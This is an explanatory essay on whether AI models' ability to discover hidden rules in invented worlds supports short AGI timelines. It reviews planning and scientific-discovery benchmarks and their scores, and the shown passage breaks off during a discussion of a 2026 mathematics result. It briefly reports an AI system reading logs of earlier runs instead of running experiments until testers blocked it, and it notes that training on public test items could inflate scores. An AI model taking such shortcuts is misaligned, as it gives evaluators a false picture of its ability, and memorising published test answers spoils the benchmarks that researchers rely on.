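# Does scientific reasoning ability in AI justify short timelines?

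## The argument from scientific reasoning to short timelines

Scientific reasoning means proposing hypotheses, choosing tests that could refute them, and revising or dropping them based on the results. For example, a baker whose loaf comes out flat may suspect dead yeast or a cold room. She stirs a little of the yeast into warm sugared water, and if it froths, she rules out dead yeast and checks the room. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do some of this. Several researchers think that a system's ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar domain bears on whether AI that matches people across the board is probably only a few years away.

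The systems discussed here are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further, using rewards, to solve problems and carry out tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, best given as a probability for each date, and a short timeline makes AGI likely within about five years. A task is out of distribution for a model if it is unlike anything in the training data, so the model cannot answer from memory. Testers want such tasks because a model trained on a large share of everything ever written can seem capable when it is only remembering. Scaffolding is the tools, prompts and programs around a model that help it work through a task.

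### Where the argument comes from

In mid-2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that developers could reach human-level AI by scaling up their existing systems, and that software might be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Around the same time, François Chollet, co-founder of a $500,000 prize for solving a set of visual puzzles called ARC, argued that LLMs match new problems against remembered ones and would never do such work, however large they became.

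In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (June 2024), the researcher who writes as eggsyntax took neither side in the dispute but considered how its outcome would affect timelines. If LLMs cannot reason generally, and neither more scale nor scaffolding can overcome this, he argued, then AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away and short timelines are less plausible. If no such limit exists, Aschenbrenner's extrapolation becomes much easier to believe.

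General reasoning, for eggsyntax, meant careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. He later narrowed this in *Numberwang* (2025) to deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation), done with few errors that a better reasoner could avoid, including in new domains. The baker uses all three when she guesses at an explanation, deduces what live yeast would do in warm water, and generalises from one spoonful to the packet.

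The June post listed three kinds of problem on which LLMs did far worse than their other abilities would suggest. One was Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver lists the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Researchers at Arizona State University had written a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the words, so that one object might "feast" another. A solver who works from the rules can still do the disguised version, though more slowly, but one who relies on remembered text about blocks will do badly. LLMs did very badly on it. The other two kinds of problem were scheduling (trips, or meetings between people with conflicting calendars) and the ARC puzzles. However, eggsyntax complained that the disguised versions use words in ways that conflict with normal English, and that most people would also fail the most heavily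 scrambled ones.

Most of this evidence was out of date within about four months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning model", which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave it the same 600 small block problems they had used to test earlier models. The best earlier LLM had solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none had reached 5% on the disguised ones. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case the old disguise had appeared in the training data, the team wrote a new one out of random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, however, it solved under a quarter, and when the team made the goal impossible, it correctly identified the problem as impossible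 only 27% of the time. A conventional planning program solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

eggsyntax took stock in November, in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). The block puzzles had largely fallen. On ARC's public problems o1-preview scored 21.2%, where OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 9%. The scheduling evidence had weakened for a duller reason: a reader had found the underlying paper full of errors. He raised his probability that the current architecture, with scaffolding, would become able to do original AI research from 65% to 80%. These were loose numbers. In June he had said of the 65% that he would neither buy nor sell a bet at that price.

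In the comments, eggsyntax made a modest claim for the update, that o1-preview had overturned the best evidence he knew of that LLMs cannot reason generally at all on new problems. His opening summary went much further, to LLMs "scaling straight to AGI" and to shorter timelines. The modest claim is well supported, including by later results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks across eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best specialised planning program, and it still solved 231 when random strings replaced every meaningful name. In four of the domains it recognised the old puzzle from its structure, so memory might have helped. In the four it never recognised, it solved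 only seven fewer tasks in total with the random strings, which shows that LLMs can now plan in unfamiliar words.

Scientists, unlike solvers of planning puzzles, have to discover the rules themselves. This is one reason the debate moved from planning to discovery, starting with *Numberwang*, a pilot in which models had to work out hidden rules about lists of numbers. *Numberwang* also aimed to find out whether LLMs could do research on their own, since a system that can may speed up AI development. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a later overview of the series, eggsyntax reported that a larger experiment had found LLMs could do research in small invented domains, though unreliably, and he considered the question answered to his satisfaction. He saw no fundamental architectural limitation that would keep LLMs from reaching AGI. Assuming progress continues as expected, with no shortage of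 data or computing power, he estimated an 85% chance that LLMs will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they will reach AGI.

In the second of those two figures, AGI means doing the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as a large majority of humans, which is a somewhat lower bar than usual. Both figures also depend on the condition about progress, and neither is tied to a date. If that condition has a 70% chance of being met, the probability of AGI is 56% (0.8 × 0.7), plus the probability that progress is slower and AGI arrives anyway.

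### The five steps

The route from a test score to a date has five steps, which most statements of the argument run together.

1. **The score shows an ability to discover.** The model passed because it formed and tested hypotheses. It did not remember the answer, find it leaked somewhere, or guess well.
2. **The ability carries over to real research.** What works in a small, tidy world also works on open problems, where measurements are noisy, experiments cost money and nobody has laid out the possible moves in advance.
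3. **The ability carries over to other kinds of thinking.** A system that can do research can also negotiate, manage a project for a year, or judge a matter on which no clear verdict ever comes back.
4. **So the architecture lacks nothing essential.** LLMs can reach AGI through more scale, more training and better scaffolding, without a breakthrough of a new kind.
5. **So AGI is near.**

The first step is a claim about one test on one day. The second extends the claim to harder and messier problems, and the third to a wider range of them. The fourth moves from what a present model does to what its successors could do, so it requires a view about which faults further development can fix. The fifth is the first to involve time. Estimating a date requires knowing how wide the remaining gaps are and how fast they are closing.

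A person can reject the argument at any of these steps. They may grant that a model discovers rules in invented worlds but doubt that it could run a real laboratory, or they may expect excellent automated chemists that cannot manage a shop. One commenter on the November post found o1's results impressive but still rejected the leap from toy problems to AGI. He argued that LLMs work inside an environment that people have prepared for them, in a language that records only what people cared to write down, and that most of the intelligence in a future AGI might have to be in the scaffolding. eggsyntax replied that predicting text well requires understanding whatever produced it, including the physical world, and that the same kind of training already worked for video. The commenter then looked into recent robotics research and conceded that it fit poorly with some of the predictions he had just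 made.

Doubts about the individual steps also compound. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has about a 33% chance of holding (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The chance that AGI arrives soon could be higher, because it could happen in a way this argument doesn't describe.

One such route leaves the chain after the second step. If LLMs become good at AI research but never at most other kinds of thinking, they might still help to build systems that are good at the rest. eggsyntax noted that many fast scenarios, including *Situational Awareness*, depend on LLMs speeding up AI research in this way. The third and fourth steps then hardly matter, since the architecture that reaches AGI may be one that LLMs helped to invent. This version of the argument depends almost entirely on the second step, which has to hold for AI research in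 particular.

### The reverse argument

The same reasoning can be reversed to argue for long timelines. If models fail at simple unfamiliar tasks, they cannot generalise, so AGI needs a breakthrough and is therefore far off. The June post contained a conditional form of this argument, and Kaj Sotala (2025) asserted it outright in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*.

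Sotala gave several leading models a sliding-tile puzzle with nine squares and three gaps. They moved pieces diagonally, which the rules forbid, and in one answer a piece vanished from the board and later reappeared. GPT-4.5 offered a 30-move solution as the shortest, when 15 moves are enough. But when Sotala first asked Anthropic's Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, and when he then gave it the actual puzzle, it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. He took this to mean that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not recognize that the situation called for it. He concluded that AI was unlikely to become vastly superhuman within a few years without a new breakthrough, and he called forecasts that it would implausible.

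He added that if later models solved every task on his list, his view would not change at all, because laboratories could read the post and train for those tasks. This position is consistent, because a puzzle that can be informative whether a model passes or fails when nobody has trained for it is much less informative a year later, once the answer is in circulation. Still, eggsyntax has accused LLM sceptics in general of moving the goalposts, and the complaint has some merit, because if failing a test counts against an ability, passing the same test has to count at least a little in its favour. The natural response to Sotala's position is a test that nobody can train for because its rules do not exist until the moment of testing.

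He was also less certain than his title suggests. He initially gave about a 70% chance that reasoning models left his view unchanged, but lowered it to at most 30% after discussion with readers.

Even if these failures show that LLMs can never become AGI, AGI may not be far away. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). The timeline depends on how large a new idea the field needs. His list of landmarks on the way to present models runs from neural networks in the 1950s through the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017) and chatbots (2022) to models that reason at length before answering (2024). The last three gaps are seven, five and two years. These shrinking gaps prove little, because nobody yet knows which of the latest ideas will look like landmarks in 2050, and such lists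 therefore tend to overrate recent ones. But breakthroughs have taken anywhere from two to forty years, so the need for one doesn't tell us how far away AGI is.

### "No known barrier" and "soon"

The forward argument has the same weakness. Researchers have proved that the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, can in principle carry out general reasoning if it can write out intermediate steps. eggsyntax cited one such proof in June 2024 and correctly concluded that general reasoning can't be ruled out, but that the proof doesn't show that training on text produces it.

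*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* (2024), a reply to his June post, illustrates the difference with a parable. On another Earth, people invest heavily in machines that sort lists by insertion, taking each item in turn and sliding it into its place. Sceptics keep naming a length of list that the machines will never manage, and they are wrong every time, because insertion sort works on a list of any length. But they are right to suspect a practical limit, because sorting a long enough list this way takes too much computation. The work grows roughly with the square of the length, N², while better methods need about N log N steps. For a million items, that is on the order of a trillion steps against 20 million. For a billion items, the better method needs about 30 million times fewer steps.

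The worry about LLMs has the same form. If they rely mostly on memorised facts and routines, the size they need will grow with the variety of the world, whereas a system that learns efficiently on the spot could stay small. Readers of the parable had a good answer, which was that LLMs only need to outperform people at a price somebody will pay, or become good enough to help fix their own defects, even if they are inefficient in absolute terms. Whether they can do either depends on costs and rates of improvement, so reasoning alone can't settle it.

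Someone can agree with eggsyntax that nothing in the architecture of LLMs rules out AGI and still expect AGI in 2045. A short timeline also requires a claim about speed. In passing, eggsyntax claims that LLMs tend to become reliable, on a fairly predictable schedule, at things they can at first do only occasionally. The fifth step relies heavily on this claim, which a test of discovery cannot establish.

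### Why the answer matters for safety work

People who work on AI safety have little money and few researchers, and they must choose what to work on before they know the answer. *Numberwang* gives this as a reason for its experiment. It says that disagreement over general reasoning spreads the field's resources across a range of timelines, a problem that the companies scaling up the models hardly share. Tsvi argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that people trying to reduce the risk of human extinction put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years, at the expense of plans that need longer.

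The fourth and fifth steps affect different parts of that choice. Whether LLMs will lead to AGI affects what to study. If they will, methods for reading and checking an LLM's written reasoning may apply directly to the systems that matter most. Otherwise, some of that work will have to start over. How soon AGI comes affects how long a project can take to produce useful results. Treating the two steps as one question makes it easy to miss two options. A funder who accepts the fourth step but doubts the fifth has good reason to back slow, basic research on LLMs, and someone who expects a new architecture within five years would want quick work that does not depend on how the system is built.

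Planners who follow the prevailing mood about AI timelines will change course often. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes the recent swings in *what the hell happened with agi timelines*. The first reasoning models shortened many people's forecasts in late 2024 and early 2025, scepticism returned later in 2025, and by early 2026 many experts were predicting an imminent explosion in AI capability. It says the systems themselves just became a bit more useful every month over the same period. A doctoral project or a new research institute takes longer than that whole cycle to produce results.

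## What experiments in invented worlds show

The first step of the argument, inferring an ability from a score, fails if the model only memorized the answer. Ordinary science questions can't rule this out, because a model that correctly explains why planets move in ellipses may be repeating a textbook explanation from its training data. So testers make up a rule, hide it inside a program, and have the model run experiments to find it.

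A model can still guess, and a lucky guess gets the same score as a good investigation. Evaluators need to read transcripts as well as scores to tell the two apart.

### One session, step by step

For *Numberwang*, the pilot from January 2025, eggsyntax and his collaborators wrote 60 candidate rules about lists of whole numbers and drew 10 of them, spread evenly from easy to hard. The easiest was that the numbers must increase. The hardest was that each number must equal the first non-zero digit of one seventeenth of the number before it.

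Each session starts with three lists that obey the hidden rule. The model writes down six simple hypotheses that fit them, picks the most likely, and proposes five new lists as a test. A second model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, is given the rule and reports which of the five obey it. The first model then revises its hypotheses and proposes five more lists, for up to 19 rounds. When it is confident, it states a final answer. Claude then judges whether that answer would accept the same lists as the real rule. Its instructions are to be lenient, and the majority of three votes decides. The first model's prompt includes repeated warnings against confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for evidence that supports what one already believes.

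In one session, OpenAI's o1-preview had to work out the rule that the number of items in a list must be prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). Its three starting lists had five, three and seven items. It first suspected that the numbers in a list had to share a factor, and tested five lists. All five passed, including 4, 9, 25, which share no factor, so it dropped the idea. Next it tried zero, negative numbers, decimals, an empty list and a list of repeats. Only the decimals and the empty list failed. In the third round, every list with a single item failed. One of those items was 100, so the model added a condition that all numbers must lie between −99 and 99. In the fourth round, lists containing −100 and 100 passed, so it dropped that condition. It then answered that any list of two or more whole numbers obeys the rule.

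That answer is wrong, because a list of four items fails. Parts of the session were good science, since the model abandoned two ideas as soon as the results went against them. But of its 20 test lists, 11 had exactly three items and none had more. Testing one list of four would have refuted its final answer, and it had 15 rounds left. It had already seen lists of two, three, five and seven items pass, and those lengths are the first four primes. The feedback may have made the task harder, because Claude rejected the list of three decimals although three is prime. That was defensible in a game about whole numbers, but it drew the model's attention to the kind of number instead of the length of the list.

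A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, had a session that counts as a success. The rule was that no number may repeat, and Qwen's first six guesses included "no repeated numbers". One of its first five lists contained a repeat, and that list failed. Every list Qwen tried afterwards obeyed its guess, and it then declared the matter settled. Qwen passed and o1-preview failed, though o1-preview did far more testing. The difference came mostly from whether the first guesses included the right rule, and *Numberwang* reports that this sometimes decided the outcome in other sessions too.

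### What the pilot's scores can support

Of the 11 models, four solved none of the 10 rules, five solved one, and o1-preview solved three. Claude 3.6 Sonnet solved four, but its success rate on reruns was only 30%. The team had also spent about seven hours improving the prompt, largely by testing it on that model.

In about a quarter of cases, mainly with the smaller models, the output broke the required format, which is not evidence of good or bad reasoning. Apart from that, the most common fault was confirmation bias. Some models also responded to a refuted hypothesis by adding exceptions to save it. The smaller models made arithmetic mistakes.

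People do some of this too. The pilot imitates an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960 (the post misdates it to 2019). Wason told his subjects that 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and let them propose other triples. Many tried only triples such as 8, 10, 12 and concluded that the rule was even numbers going up by two, but the actual rule was any increasing numbers. Only about 20% found it. That figure isn't a human baseline for the pilot, because Wason deliberately chose a misleading example and tested only one rule, which the pilot's designers rated the easiest of theirs. The designers also played four rounds against each other, with different rules, and solved all four, in 2, 4, 5 and 11 turns. These rounds were informal, and people who have spent weeks designing such a game are not typical players.

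Ten rules also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model has the same chance of solving each rule of this kind, a score of four out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. At a true rate of 12%, the model would solve four or more rules in only about one in 40 such tests, and at 74% it would solve four or fewer about equally rarely. For a model that solved none, the interval runs from 0% to about 31%, because a model with a 31% chance per rule fails all ten with probability 0.69^10 ≈ 0.025. The intervals for the best and worst models in the pilot overlap. Estimating a rate near 40% to within ten percentage points would take about 90 rules.

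The team called the result ambiguous, with "signs of life" in the top systems, and the numbers don't justify a stronger claim. The team also knew that some of their rules were probably in the training data, which may be why a variant of a famous number sequence was easier than they had expected.

Their planned successor dealt with this by generating whole domains at random, including the names. A domain might contain eight "zorples", each with some amount of "zibblosity", which doubles whenever someone "splorficates" the zorple. Several causes would act at once, and the testers could make the domain as simple or as complicated as they liked. The model decides which experiments to run, and an automated lab assistant performs them and reports the results without making suggestions. At the end, the testers check whether the model can predict the results of new experiments or write down the laws.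 The project was due to run until April 2025. There seems to be no full write-up with scores for each model, only the brief verdict in eggsyntax's later overview, so outsiders can't easily weigh the data behind it. Other groups have since built similar tests and published them in detail.

### When the testers supply the variables

These tests differ most in how much information they give the model at the start. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gives a good deal, including which quantities matter. The benchmark alters the mathematics of 12 known laws of physics. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, so that doubling the distance divides the force by 2.8 instead of 4. The model chooses two masses and a distance, reads off the force, repeats this as often as it needs to, and submits a formula. Each of the 108 altered laws appears alone,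 inside a simple experiment, and inside a complicated one where the model has to infer the force from something like an orbit, which makes 324 tasks.

Across 324 tasks, each run four times, GPT-5 found the right form of the law 75.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4%. Three models without reasoning training stayed below 10%. On the hardest laws in the most complicated experiments, GPT-5 fell to 40.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16.7%, and no other model reached 6%. With that many runs, luck can't explain gaps this large. Recalling the textbook law gives the wrong answer, so recall can't explain the successes either, though knowing what physical laws usually look like must help a great deal.

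When Zheng and colleagues added a trace of random error to the measurements, GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped by 12–16%. When they let models run their own programs, the weaker models improved while the stronger ones got slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. The stronger models mostly used the programs to fit curves, and they probably did worse because they stopped looking for a better law once a curve fit well. This explanation rests on a correlation. The team could read the reasoning of only one of these models, and that model used fewer exploratory phrases ("what if", "alternatively") once it could run programs.

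### When the kind of law is unknown

In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the model is no longer told what kind of law to look for. The team built 22 simulated worlds with strange physics. In one, a force fades out beyond a certain range. In another, the force alternates between attraction and repulsion, and a third contains massive particles hidden from the model. In each of up to 16 rounds, the model releases test particles, chooses when to measure them, and receives slightly noisy positions and speeds. It then submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts motion. The model passes if the program's error on new particles is below 10% and a grading model, using an expert's answer key, scores the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

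These results cover six of the 11 models: the five that passed most worlds on one try, and GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5. The error scale is relative, and predicting the average position every time would score roughly 1.

| Model | Worlds passed on one try | Worlds passed within five tries | Average explanation score (0 to 1) | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
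| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half the worlds, and only when a world counted as passed if any of five separate attempts succeeded. Its single-attempt rate of 26% is the better measure of discovery, because a scientist with five theories has no examiner to point out the right one. That rate is still far higher than that of GPT-5.4, which passed under 1%.

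In two attempts at the world with the flipping force that differed only in random seed, Claude Opus 4.7 passed once and failed once. In the first, it noticed that the particles' speeds were rising and falling, so it measured over much longer times and found the rhythm of the flips. In the second, it guessed a simple attraction from early data, then measured over shorter and shorter times, over which the force looks constant, so every result agreed with the guess. It submitted after five of its 16 rounds and failed. The second attempt went wrong much as o1-preview's had, since neither model ran the test that could have refuted its theory.

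The worlds in which the strongest agents failed contain something hidden. In the world with unseen mass, neither leading model proposed unseen particles in any of its failed runs. Claude Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could cause and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In a world with three types of particle, it worked out in two runs that the particles pulled with different strengths, but then dismissed the finding as overfitting. The models have certainly read about dark matter, but they failed to see that the concept applied, which is the same fault that Sotala found with his sliding tiles.

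Some failures had little to do with science, however, so the scores can understate ability as well as exaggerate it. In four of its five attempts at a world with a plain inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the force correctly but failed because its program broke down when a particle flew straight through the centre.

### When nobody asks the question

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave models no specific question to answer. Their framework, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with some balls and a box and tells it to explore freely and report what it learns. The model can push, throw and lift things and build instruments. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics is different. For example, heavier objects may fall more slowly. The prompt doesn't mention this change. A report counts as a discovery if it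 states the altered law correctly and the model's own experiments support everything in it.

GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. The transcripts contain some elegant work. In one room, red and blue balls changed colour when they collided, which could mean that they swapped colours or that each flipped to the other colour. Both explanations fit everything seen so far. GPT-6 Astra knocked two red balls together, since swapping would leave both red and flipping would turn both blue. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping. In another room, a stationary red ball began to roll on its own. GPT-6 Astra put off its planned test and found out why, while Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

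GPT-6 Astra scored 16.7% overall and Claude Opus 5 scored 0%, but they were close on correctness alone, at 19.0% (eight of 42 runs) and 16.7% (seven of 42). Claude Opus 5's overall score was 0% because the grader found that none of its reports were fully supported by the record, while 97.6% of GPT-6 Astra's were. The grader was an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and it gave the two OpenAI models in the test the two highest marks for support. That may be because they overclaim less, but nobody compared the grader's verdicts with those of human experts, so the ranking deserves little weight.

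GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate rose from 7 of 42 runs to 12 of 42 (28.6%) when it was told that physical laws might be altered and given a clue specific to the room. This is weak evidence that asking the right question is the hard part, because chance alone could easily produce the increase and the clue may have helped more than being told that laws might be altered. The result from the unaltered room is more worrying for step one, because the ability to discover includes recognizing when there is nothing to find. In that room, 36.1% of reports included a nonexistent law or an unsupported explanation of ordinary physics.

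### When the concepts are missing

The hardest of these worlds, in *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), requires the model to give up a theory that works and invent the ideas for its replacement. The model first learns a theory in which 36 objects, spread over five workplaces, each work separately and at their own rate. This theory fits the training examples exactly. In the main world, however, groups of objects share one worker, who serves them in turn, though each object seems to have its own. Each workplace shows a different oddity, which has a plausible local explanation. The model has 200 actions, after which it must predict three instrument readings following a change it has never seen.

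The team tested 11 models in a simple loop, and tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in their makers' software for long tasks. On average, the 11 models rejected the false theory in 46.1% of the episodes where they had to find its replacement without help. None of them proposed the hidden worker. No system predicted all three readings within 200 actions, although a script programmed with what to look for needed only 39. With 600 actions and a lot of help, one system did so once.

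Li and colleagues also ran a version in which a document explains the central idea at the start. The models then intervened about three times as often but established only about one more of the 18 possible findings. Even when given the idea, they had trouble combining evidence from five places, so the missing concept is not the only obstacle.

Scores on these tests fall from 76% when testers supply the variables to zero when the model must invent them, but the results aren't directly comparable. The tests used different models, budgets and graders, and the later worlds are bigger, so the decline reflects length and difficulty as well as originality. The drop is still consistent with the transcripts, in which models do well when they can search among laws of a familiar type and badly when none of their initial ideas is right.

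### Predicting well and explaining correctly

A formula can fit every measurement so far and still be wrong about what produces them. A café owner who predicts ice cream sales from the calendar alone may do well for years, since sales are high in July and low in January, but the forecast fails in a cold July because heat drives the sales. This matters a great deal for step one, because flexible curve-fitting gets a good prediction score without any discovery.

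In the table above, GPT-5.5 has the smallest prediction error, but Claude Opus 4.7 has the best explanations. On the 11 public worlds, GPT-5.5 predicted well enough in 35 of 55 attempts, compared with 25 for Claude. Across the full set, though, Claude passes more worlds when the explanation counts too. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its numbers. Its explanations barely improved after the fourth round of experiments, while Claude's kept improving up to the sixteenth.

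*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a larger set of tasks, SciLaws-Bench, built from 118 current research problems in six disciplines. In half of the benchmark, models look for a formula that fits real data, and a grader checks whether the formula also makes scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more sensible one only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that does not exist in nature.

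The other half of SciLaws-Bench is again set in an invented world. It adds a scientifically plausible term that appears in no paper to each published formula, then lets models query a simulator that uses the altered formula. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of problems and GPT-4o-mini in none. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs, all 14 models recovered the textbook part but none found the added term. GPT-6's success at fitting a problem's real data was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with whether it recovered that problem's hidden law. Recovering hidden laws is therefore better evidence that a model can discover things, and its fit to real data adds little.

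Grading explanations is also difficult. Wiemann and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3.5 predicted motion almost perfectly with an inverse-square force but scored only 5 out of 10 for its explanation, because it missed the unusual field equation behind the force. In a flat, two-dimensional world, one version of that equation produces exactly an inverse-square force with a strength of 1/(2π), or about 0.16, which matches the model's estimate. The model may therefore have found the right force and lost marks for not identifying the equation behind it, which is a failure of discovery only if discovery requires that deeper explanation.

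### Objections to the scores

One objection is that models tested without tools do worse than they could. A commenter on *Numberwang* predicted that Claude 3.6 Sonnet would solve at least 70% of the rules if it had decent tools, such as a way to write each hypothesis as a short program and check it against every list so far. eggsyntax thought this about 30% likely. He had deliberately limited the help he gave the models because he did not want to publish methods that make models better at research.

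Later work supports the commenter's general point. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaffold that keeps a tree of hypotheses with the evidence for and against each. It makes the model compare four candidates whenever it proposes a new idea, and review the whole record before submitting. On the NewtonBench tasks, the scaffold raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 46.6% to 60.9% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 37.7% to 53.0%. On DiscoverPhysics, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score within three tries rose from 18.2% to 36.4%, although those figures correspond to two and four worlds out of 11. The system's findings still count as discoveries, because the scaffold contains no physics and the same model makes all the judgements.

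Scores without a scaffold are therefore best read as lower limits. With the scaffold, the share of runs in which the model noticed conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, while the share in which it explored too narrow a range of ideas fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. Li and colleagues tried three other scaffolds on five of their models, and none produced an exact prediction within the 200 actions.

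Models used as graders appear fairly reliable where someone has checked them. The NewtonBench grader agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time on whether two formulas were equivalent. Huang and colleagues found that their graders agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The grader of explanations in DiscoverPhysics was an older Claude model that might favour its own family, but it preferred GPT-5.5's explanations whenever the models had eight rounds or fewer. Only LongChang's grader had no such check.

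The lack of human scores is a bigger problem. NewtonBench, DiscoverPhysics and LongChang don't compare models with people, so nobody knows whether 26% on a single try at a strange universe is poor or excellent. Wason's results are a reason to doubt that people would do well. SciLaws-Bench partly fills this gap. Its real-data half compares each model's formula with the best one scientists have published, which is scored 0.5. GPT-6 averaged 0.51, GPT-5.5 0.50 and Claude Opus 5.5 0.49, so the leading models' formulas fit the data about as well as the published ones. Scientists often accept a slightly worse fit for a simpler and more meaningful formula, so this comparison slightly favors the models.

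The objection most relevant to step one is that the invented rules resemble real ones. NewtonBench keeps the general shape of each real law. Physicists have names for most of the strange worlds in DiscoverPhysics, so a model could pass by trying known kinds of exotic physics one by one. Some designers try to measure how much this prior knowledge helps. PhysGym, an earlier set of 97 interactive problems, varies how much background the model receives. Huang and colleagues tested recall more directly by asking every model to write down each published formula before it saw any data. All 14 models could recall 11 of the formulas, and no model could recall any of another 46. Recall helped a lot with the published part of a law, which models recovered in 92% of the problems whose formulas they could all recall and 61% of those whose formulas none could. It made no difference to recovering the complete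 hidden law, which models did in an average of 12–13% of problems in both groups. GPT-6 recovered 39% of the complete laws where no model could recall the formula, close to its 42% overall.

This is the best evidence that the leading models can pass such tests without remembering the answer, and it is enough to accept the first step for laws whose variables the testers supply. It does not cover worlds like that of Li and colleagues, where the model has to find the variables. Later scores in that world will also be harder to interpret, because the team has published the hidden law in full and future models may read about it in training. Wiemann and colleagues, by contrast, keep half of their worlds private. They also point out that models do much better in five tries than in one. This suggests that developers could raise the score by training on the test, though such a gain might not carry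 over to other kinds of discovery.

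## From invented worlds to real research

The second step of the argument is that a model which can discover rules in an invented world can also do real research. Sceptics call these worlds toy tasks, with good reason. In DiscoverPhysics, a model can release test particles and choose when to measure them, but it can do little else. Each experiment takes little effort and returns its result at once. There is also certain to be a law to find, because the testers put it there.

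A working scientist has none of these advantages. She has to pick a question, and most are either dull or hopeless. She may spend two years building an instrument before she gets a first reading. If the reading looks strange, she has to work out whether it is a new effect or a fault such as a loose cable. Then she has to judge whether the answer matters, which she can't learn from any simulator.

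In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research-funding agency ARIA describes five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules, and an LLM system called Albert that explores them with simulated instruments. ARIA warns that the results measure scientific search under controlled conditions, not discovery from start to finish.

ARIA defends the use of invented worlds by arguing that a model still has to intervene, observe and revise in them. Research requires that cycle, along with a great deal else. On this view, failure in an invented world is strong evidence that a model can't do research, but success is only weak evidence that it can.

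By that standard the leading models of spring 2026 were borderline. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of Albert's chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. The scoring was generous, since ARIA counted each model's best run out of three and did not penalise false rules. In early runs the system sometimes read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. ARIA blocked this to keep the runs independent, although in real research scientists are expected to read their predecessors' notes.

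The mathematical results of 2026 are a problem for both the objection and the reply, because models that do badly in invented worlds have settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for generations.

### Three conjectures in 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found a scaled grid that does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

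OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be as large as 0.014. So when the number of points grows a millionfold, the guaranteed number of pairs per point grows by about a fifth (10^(6 × 0.014) ≈ 1.21). With Erdős's grid, the gain from each further millionfold increase shrinks towards zero.

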